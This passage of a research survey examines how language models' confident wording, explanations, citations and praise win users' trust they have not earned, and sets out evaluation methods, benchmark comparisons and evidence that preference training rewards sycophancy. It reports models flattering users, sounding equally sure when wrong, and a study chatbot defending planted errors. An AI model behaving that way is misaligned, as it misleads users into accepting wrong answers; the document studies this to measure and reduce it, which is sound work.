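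However, people's final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate in the simulation. Most participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People can use calibrated wording to decide which answers to doubt, but they also need a better source to turn to, such as the internet access that Kim and colleagues' participants had.

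Asking a model how sure it is isn't a reliable enough check on its own, because models overrate their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In ordinary chat format, the assistants were more accurate than the original models, but their average calibration error was about 22 points, compared with 6 for the originals. The researchers cite evidence that reward models contribute to this by favouring confident answers.

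The models also reported more confidence in the same answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. The average difference was 0.27 on a scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers from 0 to 1. Presenting the answer as the user's made the models' confidence more realistic without retraining. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so bigger commercial systems may behave differently.

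### A confident tone and missed errors

Most of this evidence concerns certainty about an answer, but *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the tone of the reasoning behind an answer. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short moral scenario, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Tone varied separately from these errors and was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

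| Tone | Reported an error in the reasoning | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, but tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust. Participants reported an error in 58% of flawed cases, averaged over the three kinds of flaw, and in 15.5% of sound ones. The rates for the three tones average only 46%, so they appear to include the sound cases, and with them some false alarms. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any, rather than worse at finding them. In signal detection terms, that would be a looser cut-off for acceptance, with no loss of sensitivity.

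Participants noticed missing steps least often, reporting an error in 39% of those cases, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. A confident tone also had its largest effect when steps were missing. Participants who overlooked a flaw trusted the system about as much as those who read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who reported a flaw gave it 1.99. These groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that a flaw reduces trust only if someone notices it.

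The use of moral questions may also explain why tone had so little effect on agreement. Readers can judge a moral scenario by their own values, but they rely more on a model's tone when they don't know a fact. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, which used factual and academic questions, people's estimates rose at each step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure".

### Explanations and their length

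That experiment also varied length. Some responses gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, with a median of 9 words. Others added a short explanation (medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (medians of 64 to 115). People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones.

The extra text didn't help participants judge. On the pairwise measure, where guessing scores 50%, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. An explanation is more than a conversational move, because it contains reasons that someone could check. These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check them, but a physicist might well have found the mistake in a long explanation of a collision.

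Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded which answers people accepted. They gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The eight answers each person saw covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
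|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so a wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

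Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two, so this is poor evidence that explanations helped them tell right from wrong answers. When no sources were given, participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 out of 7 and for right ones at 5.52. Explanations also reduced how often they wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% to 28%, though such a question could have exposed the error.

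Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, a share of roughly half, which refuted its own answer. People accepted 70% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally and only on certain questions, so the questions may explain part of the difference.

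Other research on explanations is more mixed. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, cite one earlier study in which explaining an AI's output increased trust and three that found no significant effect. They suggest that the studies may disagree because researchers define and measure trust differently. Koch describes work in which explanations made people more aware of what they knew and better at deciding what to leave to the AI, when the explanations made clear where the model's reasoning differed from their own.

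An explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes whether an explanation seems coherent to people, whether it helps them with a task and whether it reflects the model's actual process. For example, Kim and colleagues (2025) produced each explanation in their experiment by telling a model which answer to defend. These explanations were fluent and well rated, but they were not evidence that the model would have chosen those answers itself.

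### Citations as decoration

Sources had a better effect than explanations in that experiment. When there was no explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation as well brought acceptance of wrong answers almost back to its original level. However, the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong, so the experiment can't show what decorative citations do.

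Ding and colleagues tested irrelevant citations. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers added zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw search results relevant to the answer, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

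Citations increased trust even when they were random, though not as much as relevant citations did. Five citations did no better than one. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over its number, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Most of the time they couldn't have known whether a citation was relevant, so the trust it added was unearned.

People who checked the citations tended to report less trust. Checking may have exposed bad links, or people may have checked when they were already suspicious, as the researchers had predicted. The experiment measured trust but not whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether irrelevant citations lead people to accept more wrong answers.

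Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, recorded whether people accepted answers in a six-person pilot. Participants accepted 63% of unhedged answers with a matching citation and 60% of those with an unrelated one. They opened the source for 30% of answers without a hedge and 70% of answers with one. The sample is far too small for firm conclusions, but if larger experiments confirm that hedges lead people to open the source more often, a hedge next to a citation could be more useful than either alone.

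Opening a source doesn't always protect people from a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% when people had links but ignored them. The researchers picked the three links at random from a longer list, so some may not have contained enough information to show that Theta's answer was wrong.

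## Building an evaluation that detects unearned trust

To show that a move earns a model trust it doesn't deserve, an evaluator has to show that the model makes the move, that the move is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right, and that people accept more wrong answers because of it. Counting moves in the model's answers shows how common they are and how well they indicate a right answer. Only an experiment on people can show whether a move changes what they accept. Counting is cheaper because it needs no participants, so it makes sense to do it first and test only the moves that look suspicious.

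### Counting moves in right and wrong answers

The evaluator asks the model questions with known answers and marks each reply right or wrong. The questions should sound like they come from real users, because models rarely respond to a bare quiz question with sympathy or praise. For example, "Does ibuprofen interact with warfarin?" could become "My dad's on warfarin and I gave him ibuprofen for his back. Was that stupid?" The model should also run with the product's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), because it affects the model's manner.

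Coders then label the moves using the procedure described earlier, without knowing which answers are right. Someone who knows an answer is wrong may be quicker to call its tone overconfident.

The more accurate the model, the more questions it takes to collect enough wrong answers. A model that is right 95% of the time gives about 50 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, so collecting 300 takes about 6,000 questions. Harder questions yield more errors, but the model may write differently about them, so the evaluator should report those results separately.

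A language model can label thousands of answers, provided someone checks its labels against people's. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, did this for 17,930 turns of conversation between a chatbot and its users. Two people independently coded 100 of the chatbot's turns, and the turns on which they agreed became an answer key. A model could label a given move only if its agreement with the key was no more than 0.05 below the two people's agreement with each other. One mid-priced model qualified for most moves, with a kappa of 0.95 on validation and 0.97 on restatement. It failed on challenges, which require judging who raised a doubt first, so a more capable model labeled those. The two people had a kappa of only 0.72 with each other on validation and on restatement. The model's higher scores don't show that it codes better than they do, because the key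 left out every turn on which they disagreed, and those were probably the hardest.

### Comparing the two rates

How much a move should change a reader's belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears in right answers divided by how often it appears in wrong ones. If assertive phrasing appears in 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or 1.06. A reader who thought an answer was 70% likely to be right started with odds of 7:3, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.06 gives odds of 2.47, or a probability of about 71%, so the assertive phrasing justifies raising the reader's belief by about one percentage point.

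If these rates came from 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.00 to 1.12, and even a ratio of 1.12 would justify raising a 70% belief only to 72%. With 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, the interval would run from 0.89 to 1.25, and the evaluator couldn't conclude much. A small sample will often fail to show that a ratio differs from 1, but that failure isn't evidence that the move is uninformative. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by choosing a range in advance, such as 0.83 to 1.2, and calling a move uninformative only if the whole interval falls inside it. A ratio in that range would leave a 70% belief between 66% and 74%.

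The evaluator should also work out what a move's absence implies. In the example, 10% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones lack assertive phrasing, a ratio of 0.67, so a reader who notices that it's missing should lower their confidence that the answer is right from 70% to about 61%. Only about 12% of answers lack it, so readers rarely get this useful information.

Combining subjects can distort these ratios. A model might hedge more about law than geography and also make more mistakes about law. Hedges would then appear more often in wrong answers overall, even if they were equally common in right and wrong answers within each subject. Users know which subject they asked about, so the ratio within that subject matters more to them.

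### The paired-response test

The paired-response test compares how people treat the same answer with and without the move.

1. Choose right and wrong answers from the model's own output, on questions that participants can't easily answer themselves.
2. Write two versions of each answer, one with the move and one without it.
3. Check that both versions have the same content.
4. Assign participants to one version at random.
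5. Record each participant's own answer, show the model's answer and record whether they accept it.
6. Compare acceptance between versions, separately for right and wrong answers.

Checking that the two versions match in content takes the most care. Two people who don't know the purpose of the study can list the claims, reasons and warnings in each version, and the evaluator discards any pair whose lists differ. Other people should rate how clear each version is. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested how models judge answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in an emotional tone. They warn that the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may explain only part of the result.

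A move also adds words, which can have an effect of their own. A third version with a neutral filler, such as "Here is the answer to your question", helps separate the effect of the move from the effect of the extra words. Lukassen and colleagues used a similar control when they told models that an answer's author belonged to a particular group, such as refugees. This changed the models' verdicts no more than a note calling the author a software engineer did, so without that control the changes could have been mistaken for prejudice.

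An evaluation needs fewer participants if each one sees both versions, on different questions, but seeing one version can affect how they treat the other. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, people who saw first-person hedges in some answers also became more skeptical of answers without hedges. When a move could change someone's opinion of the whole system, it is safer to show each participant only one version.

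Acceptance of wrong answers should be the main outcome, with acceptance of right answers beside it so that the evaluator can calculate discrimination. Asking for the participant's own answer first makes it possible to set aside people who already agreed with the model. When the answer is a number, the evaluator can use an established measure that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, the weight of advice, which shows how far someone moves towards the model's figure:

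weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 20, sees the model's 40 and settles on 30 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Trust ratings are worth collecting as a secondary outcome, along with whether people opened a source or asked a follow-up question. Participants could also state how likely they think each answer is to be right, which lets the evaluator compare the change in belief with the change that the likelihood ratios justify. In the example above, a reader who knew the model's habits could reasonably put the chance of being right at 71% for an assertive answer and 61% for a non-assertive one, so most of a 25-point gap would be unearned. If the move raises acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones, no likelihood ratio can justify the increase. Everyone who saw a wrong answer about medicines or money should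 get the correct one before they leave.

### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose people accept 40% of wrong answers in plain wording, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 50%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of judgements needed in each arm, meaning each version of the test, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

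With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.50, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judgements per arm. Detecting a smaller rise, from 40% to 45%, takes about 1,530 per arm.

The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but a trusting person tends to accept many answers and a suspicious one few. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the evaluator has to multiply n by

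1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person makes ten judgements and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the test needs about 730 judgements per arm, from about 73 people. Only judgements of wrong answers count, so if half the answers are wrong, each person has to judge 20 answers.

Showing that discrimination has fallen takes a larger sample, because the comparison uses four acceptance rates rather than two. If the move raises acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 50% and leaves acceptance of right answers at 80%, discrimination falls from 40 points to 30. Detecting that drop takes about 640 independent judgements of wrong answers and 640 of right answers in each arm.

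More participants can't make up for too few questions. Seven hundred judgements of eight answers mostly describe those eight answers, and one unusually convincing wrong answer could decide the result. Several dozen questions across a few subjects would be much safer, with an analysis that treats both participants and questions as samples.

### Single answers and whole conversations

A test with single answers keeps the content identical and collects many judgements from each person, but it can't show how users react when a model makes the same move twenty times. They may come to trust a warm assistant over several turns, or they may get tired of its stock phrases, as the students interviewed by a voice chatbot did.

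In a live conversation, the versions soon stop matching, because a user who feels encouraged asks a different second question and gets a different answer. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that there may be no clear moment when someone accepts or rejects advice, since people adopt part of an answer, edit it and ask again. They suggest planting errors in controlled studies, measuring how much of the model's text ends up in the user's work, and tracking how this changes from turn to turn.

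Planting errors in a long conversation gives evaluators an outcome to count. With five errors per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's decisions, detecting the same rise from 40% to 50% takes about 170 people per arm, compared with 385 for a single outcome per conversation. As a compromise, participants can read a prewritten conversation that contains the move in its earlier turns and ends with the same answer as the control. This tests whether the move builds up trust, but not whether people would have steered the conversation elsewhere.

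In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people caught errors planted in a GPT-4 chatbot's answers. They had 77 people use the chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, put 11 errors into its summary and had 20 more prepared for the trip, and it defended its errors when challenged. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. They also logged clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and used a program to group similar sequences of actions.

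Five differences in behaviour went with overreliance:

- People who kept more errors pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while careful users pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- Careful users read the task at the start, before they turned to the chatbot.
- In the ranking task, heavy relievers went back to the chatbot for nearly every item. Careful users read its answer and then ranked the items on their own.
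- Careful users edited particular words, while heavy relievers scrolled to prominent places and moved large blocks of text.
- Some heavy relievers paused before they questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer anyway.

These signs could help a developer spot overreliance during ordinary use, when nobody knows which answers are wrong. But they are correlations, and some come from very few people. The one about constantly returning to the chatbot, for example, is based on a group of seven. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot and warned them that careless work might reduce their pay. Pasting a paragraph is sensible when the paragraph is right, so an evaluator should use these signs in addition to planted errors, not in place of them.

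A reasonable order is to test many moves on single answers, then use longer conversations for the few that raise acceptance of wrong answers or that probably depend on repetition.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Most sycophancy benchmarks score the model's text and involve no real users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes three. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after an objection. An opinion test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with the user's views on philosophy, politics or language research. ELEPHANT tests for responses that protect the user's self-image. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), it scores validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing. *No Matter Who You Are* also uses SycophancyEval, in which the user responds to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't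 think that's right." The benchmark in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) scores agreement with opinions in 4,950 prompts, regardless of accuracy.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) introduces the Goal Displacement Benchmark, which tests whether replies offer support in place of help. Raters imagine deleting the purely supportive sentences and judge whether the rest is still a complete reply. For example, if someone who has lost their job asks what to do first, "Take time to process this" would be deleted, while advice to file for unemployment today would remain. In scenarios with a practical obstacle, models offered comfort in place of help in 0% to 37.7% of replies, depending on the model. When people wanted only support, some models gave unrequested solutions instead, in up to 41.9% of replies, so a low count of sympathetic phrases is not always a good result.

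Studies of reliance observe people. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) describes one such study, Rel-A.I. (2025), in which participants saw a question and only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". They then chose whether to use the chatbot's hidden answer or look the answer up themselves.

| Benchmark or study | What it scores | Known right answers? | Users' decisions? |
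|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Right answers abandoned after objections | Yes | No |
| SycophancyEval | Right answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Yes | No |
| Perez opinion test | Agreement with the user's opinion | No | No |
| *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* | Agreement with the user's opinion | No | No |
| ELEPHANT | Validation, indirect advice, accepted framing | No, but it compares models with people | No |
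| Goal Displacement Benchmark | Support that replaces help | Partly, through facts the reply must respect | No |
| Rel-A.I. | Willingness to use a hidden answer | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues' tasks | Planted errors left in people's work | Yes | Yes |

Liu and colleagues' tasks include users and known errors, but they don't vary the chatbot's wording. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which also used known errors, varied the help people had while checking a model's answers. Explanations from a model made people fast but too reliant on it. With a search tool that retrieved relevant passages, people were faster than when they read the whole document, at comparable quality. Neither study isolates a conversational move. The experiments on hedges, explanations and sources described earlier come closer, but each used a fixed set of answers, so an evaluator would have to rebuild them for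 a new model.

Measures of anthropomorphic (human-like) behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings, can leave the same gap. Ibrahim and colleagues list such language among the causes of overreliance. An evaluator can easily count how often a companion chatbot writes "I feel this in my bones", but the count doesn't show whether anyone took the chatbot's advice because of that phrase.

Details of a benchmark can also change its result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on average, and other work in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user asked a question instead of asserting something. It also says that researchers usually score sycophancy with an automated judge that nobody has checked against human perception.

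*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* proposes counting a response as sycophantic only when three conditions all hold, so that warmth alone doesn't qualify: the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model has shifted towards it, and the shift has made the response less sound. Sympathy with a disappointed student would not count unless it replaced, for example, the news that their proof was wrong. This rule improves the coding of responses, but it doesn't measure how users react to them.

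### Models as judges

Language models that pick the better of two versions of an answer have biases that don't match people's, so they are a poor substitute for human participants.

Lukassen and colleagues tested seven language models as judges, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one set of questions, both answers were correct but one was clearer. The 2026 judges picked the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time. When the researchers padded one answer or gave it a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, that rate fell to between 77% and 84% on average. Some of the fall may be justified if the rewriting made the better answer harder to follow.

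Judges sometimes change their minds when they see the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted this from the effect of each change:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the new wording − share changed by repeating the prompt

If a new tone changes 20% of a judge's verdicts and simply repeating the test changes 4%, the excess is 16 points. A judge counted as biased only if its excess was clearly above 5 points. By this measure, the 2026 judges had nearly stopped favouring an answer for its position. Their excess was at most 6 points, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Their reaction to emotional tone, however, had not weakened.

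The direction of a bias matters as much as its size. The 2026 judges marked answers down for padding, but Steyvers and colleagues' participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations. An invented citation on the better answer also biased the judges, apparently against it, while Ding and colleagues found that even irrelevant citations increase people's trust. The comparison isn't exact, because padding is not the same as explanation and some of Lukassen and colleagues' citations were implausible. Still, a developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that decorative citations reduce readers' trust.

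Assertive wording may cause the opposite problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. A judge with that bias would give an assertive wrong answer an advantage over a hedged right one. Letting the judge inspect the evidence doesn't necessarily help. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but the one that had seen a false "expert" assessment still gave the agent a failing grade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted image-judging models' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

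Adding more judges is a weak remedy because they tend to make the same mistakes. For this reason, majority voting didn't reliably improve accuracy in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). The multiplier for repeated judgements by one person also applies to multiple judges. If five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 1.7 independent judges.

Models are much better at labelling a defined move than at deciding whether a response helped. Nepal and colleagues' models matched people closely on restatement and validation. Ariel and Laban's outside raters agreed closely with the researchers on how far support had displaced help (kappa 0.82), but less with two model judges (0.49). A model can reasonably count the moves once someone has checked its accuracy, and it can flag pairs whose content may differ, but it shouldn't decide whether a move makes people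 accept an answer.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to respond as a person would. It could stand in for human participants if it reacted to wording as they do. Wang and Hu tested this by giving open models the questions from Rel-A.I. and comparing the models' choices with those of the study's 50 human participants. The averages below, over five subjects, come from their published rates.

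| Who decided | Relied after strong wording | Relied after weak wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 9% | 77 points |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 11% | 32 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35% | 0% | 35 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 77% | 16 points |

All three models reacted less than half as much as people to the difference between strong wording ("I'm certain it's") and weak wording ("I'm not sure it's"). An evaluator who trusted them would have badly underestimated how much confident wording affects people. Mistral Small, the most accurate of the four larger models in the main comparison, still missed people's rates by 22.5 points on average, compared with 27.2 points for guessing the overall human average every time.

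The choice of simulator can also determine the result. When Wang and Hu added "I'm happy to help!" before the answer, reliance shifted by 0.0, 3.0, 3.8 or 9.2 points, depending on the model. They had no matching human figure, so we can't tell which model was closest to people. Giving Phi-3.5-mini a variety of personas brought its overall rates nearer to people's but made its differences between subjects less realistic. The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters. Today's leading models may do better, but checking this would require comparing them with people on the kind of wording under test.

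Asking a simulated user how much it trusts the assistant is riskier still. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of identical models build rapport, then measured trust with a questionnaire, an investment game and attempts at persuasion. Rapport made the models easier to persuade even when the arguments stayed the same, but their questionnaire answers had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with this behaviour. The models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, were trusting copies of themselves rather than imitating people. The result is a reason to record what a simulated user does and give little weight to its ratings.

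Simulated users are still useful for piloting an experiment before recruiting paid participants. They can reveal confusing instructions, broken links or a chatbot that fails to make the intended errors.

### An audit of a reflection agent

The labelling method described above comes from an audit released in September 2026, which shows how much an evaluator can learn from transcripts alone. Nepal and colleagues examined a GPT-4o chatbot that guided 185 people through up to four sessions of reflection on their careers. The chatbot was part of a randomised trial in which other participants answered nearly identical questions in a written survey.

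In the larger of the trial's two studies, the system prompt told the chatbot not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask gently challenging questions. The chatbot validated participants in 51.7% of its turns, restated what they had said in 84% and challenged them in 1.2%. The validation figure includes short openers such as "Great"; about a third of turns had substantive praise. More than half of the participants never received a challenge.

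The praise also depended little on what people said. It followed 48% to 57% of participants' messages whether they were exploring options, describing a problem, revising a plan or typing a few words. It rose to 67% after they committed to something, and people who sounded unsure got slightly more praise than people who sounded confident. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio here because nobody can mark a stranger's choice of career right or wrong, but the pattern resembles a ratio close to 1.

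Nepal and colleagues then looked for links between the chatbot's behaviour and participants' survey answers. People who received more praise reported more doubt about their careers, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the fact that people who were doubtful at the start had drawn more praise. An evaluator who works from logs without randomising the move can easily mistake such a link for evidence that praise does harm. Praise predicted none of the other outcomes either. Of 32 tests of participants' overall experience, only one found an association that held up, which was that people who were asked more often to make a decision felt more doubt at the end.

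The audit shows that validation was frequent and nearly indiscriminate, but not whether it won the chatbot unearned trust, because the surveys didn't record whether people accepted the chatbot's claims and every participant received at least some praise. A follow-up could include factual questions about careers, such as entry requirements and application deadlines, with some deliberately wrong answers, and randomly assign who receives praise.

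### Scoring the moves

The final score should report frequency, information and persuasion separately, since a move can score high on one and low on another. The table gives invented results for a model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A move counts as frequent if it appears in at least 10% of answers. It counts as uninformative if the whole interval for its likelihood ratio lies between 0.83 and 1.2. It counts as persuasive if it raises acceptance of wrong answers by at least 5 points and the interval for that rise excludes zero. An evaluator can choose other limits but should fix them before seeing the results.

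The column for extra wrong answers accepted is the 300 wrong answers multiplied by the share that contain the move and by the rise in acceptance. It helps the evaluator set priorities. The decorative citation is almost as persuasive as assertive phrasing, but it is so rare that it does little damage unless the model starts using it more. With only 40 cases, the interval for its likelihood ratio runs from about 0.5 to 1.9, so the evaluator would need more answers before calling the citation uninformative. The evaluator also has to track acceptance of right answers, because assertive phrasing leads users to accept about 25 more of them as well as 26 more wrong ones. Whether it does harm overall depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

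| Move | Rate in right / wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Change in acceptance, right / wrong | Extra wrong answers accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive phrasing | 90% / 85% | 1.06 | +4 / +10 points | 26 | Frequent, uninformative and persuasive, so a major source of unearned trust |
| Praise of the question | 40% / 40% | 1.00 | 0 / +1 point | 1 | Frequent and uninformative, but not persuasive |
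| Decorative citation | 4% / 4% | 1.00 | +6 / +9 points | 1 | Persuasive but rare, with too few cases to tell whether it is informative |
| Restatement that reveals an assumption | 20% / 10% | 2.00 | +6 / +1 point | 0 | Frequent and informative, and the trust it adds is mostly earned |
| Specific doubt about the answer | 5% / 25% | 0.20 | −3 / −12 points | −9 | Informative, and it helps users reject wrong answers |

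## Checking whether preference training selects for the moves

An evaluation can show that a model sounds equally sure in its right and wrong answers without showing why. A developer needs to know the cause before trying to fix it, because correcting the preference data will do little if the phrasing comes from the system prompt. The usual explanation is preference training: raters like answers with the move, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and training on the scores makes the move more common. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately and with different kinds of wording, so evidence for one step doesn't establish the next.

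### What raters choose

The oldest evidence concerns agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. It described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of a rater choosing an answer, holding the others constant. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so when a user was wrong, the preference for agreement conflicted with the preference for truth.

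That analysis didn't distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction in three preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment has annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer sided with the user. On a sample of 299 answers, its judgments of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human coders 92% of the time.

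| Preference data | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Raters in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment leaned weakly towards agreement, often when the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 points in Community Alignment. The datasets differed more when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Raters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

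One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that preference data favours agreement most when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will think the correction is wrong. The 23-point margin fits this conjecture, but the three sets also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

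Agreement is part of an answer's content, so these results provide little evidence about phrases that could be deleted without changing the content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues came closer to a paired-response test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. GPT-4o then rewrote each result without the exaggeration, so both versions in a pair were its rewrites. A sycophantic version might begin "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and go on to call the question insightful. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

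Raters chose the sycophantic version about half the time, which gives no sign that they like praise for its own sake. But 100 pairs leave a margin of error of about 10 points, and telling a 55% preference from an even split would take almost 800 pairs. The arithmetic below shows that a 55% preference could matter. The rewrites also mixed praise with agreement, so dislike of one could have hidden a liking for the other.

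Raters seem to like lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from the data used to train several popular reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The answers in each pair also differed in content, so some raters may have chosen a better answer that happened to contain a list.

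### From raters' choices to a score

A reward model has to turn choices into numbers. Most assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. Under the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so the difference in score is ln(P / (1 − P)). If raters choose the answer with a move 55% of the time and the answers are otherwise the same, the reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. An even split gives a gap of zero.

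When the preference varies from pair to pair, a move can win most of its comparisons and still have a negative average gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average gap depends on the average of these logarithms, which gives heavy weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose that nine in ten sympathetic openings to some question win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth is tasteless and wins 1%. Together they win 54%, but their average gap is −0.09. Someone who surveyed raters would likely conclude that sympathy is rewarded, even though the reward model would on average score it lower.

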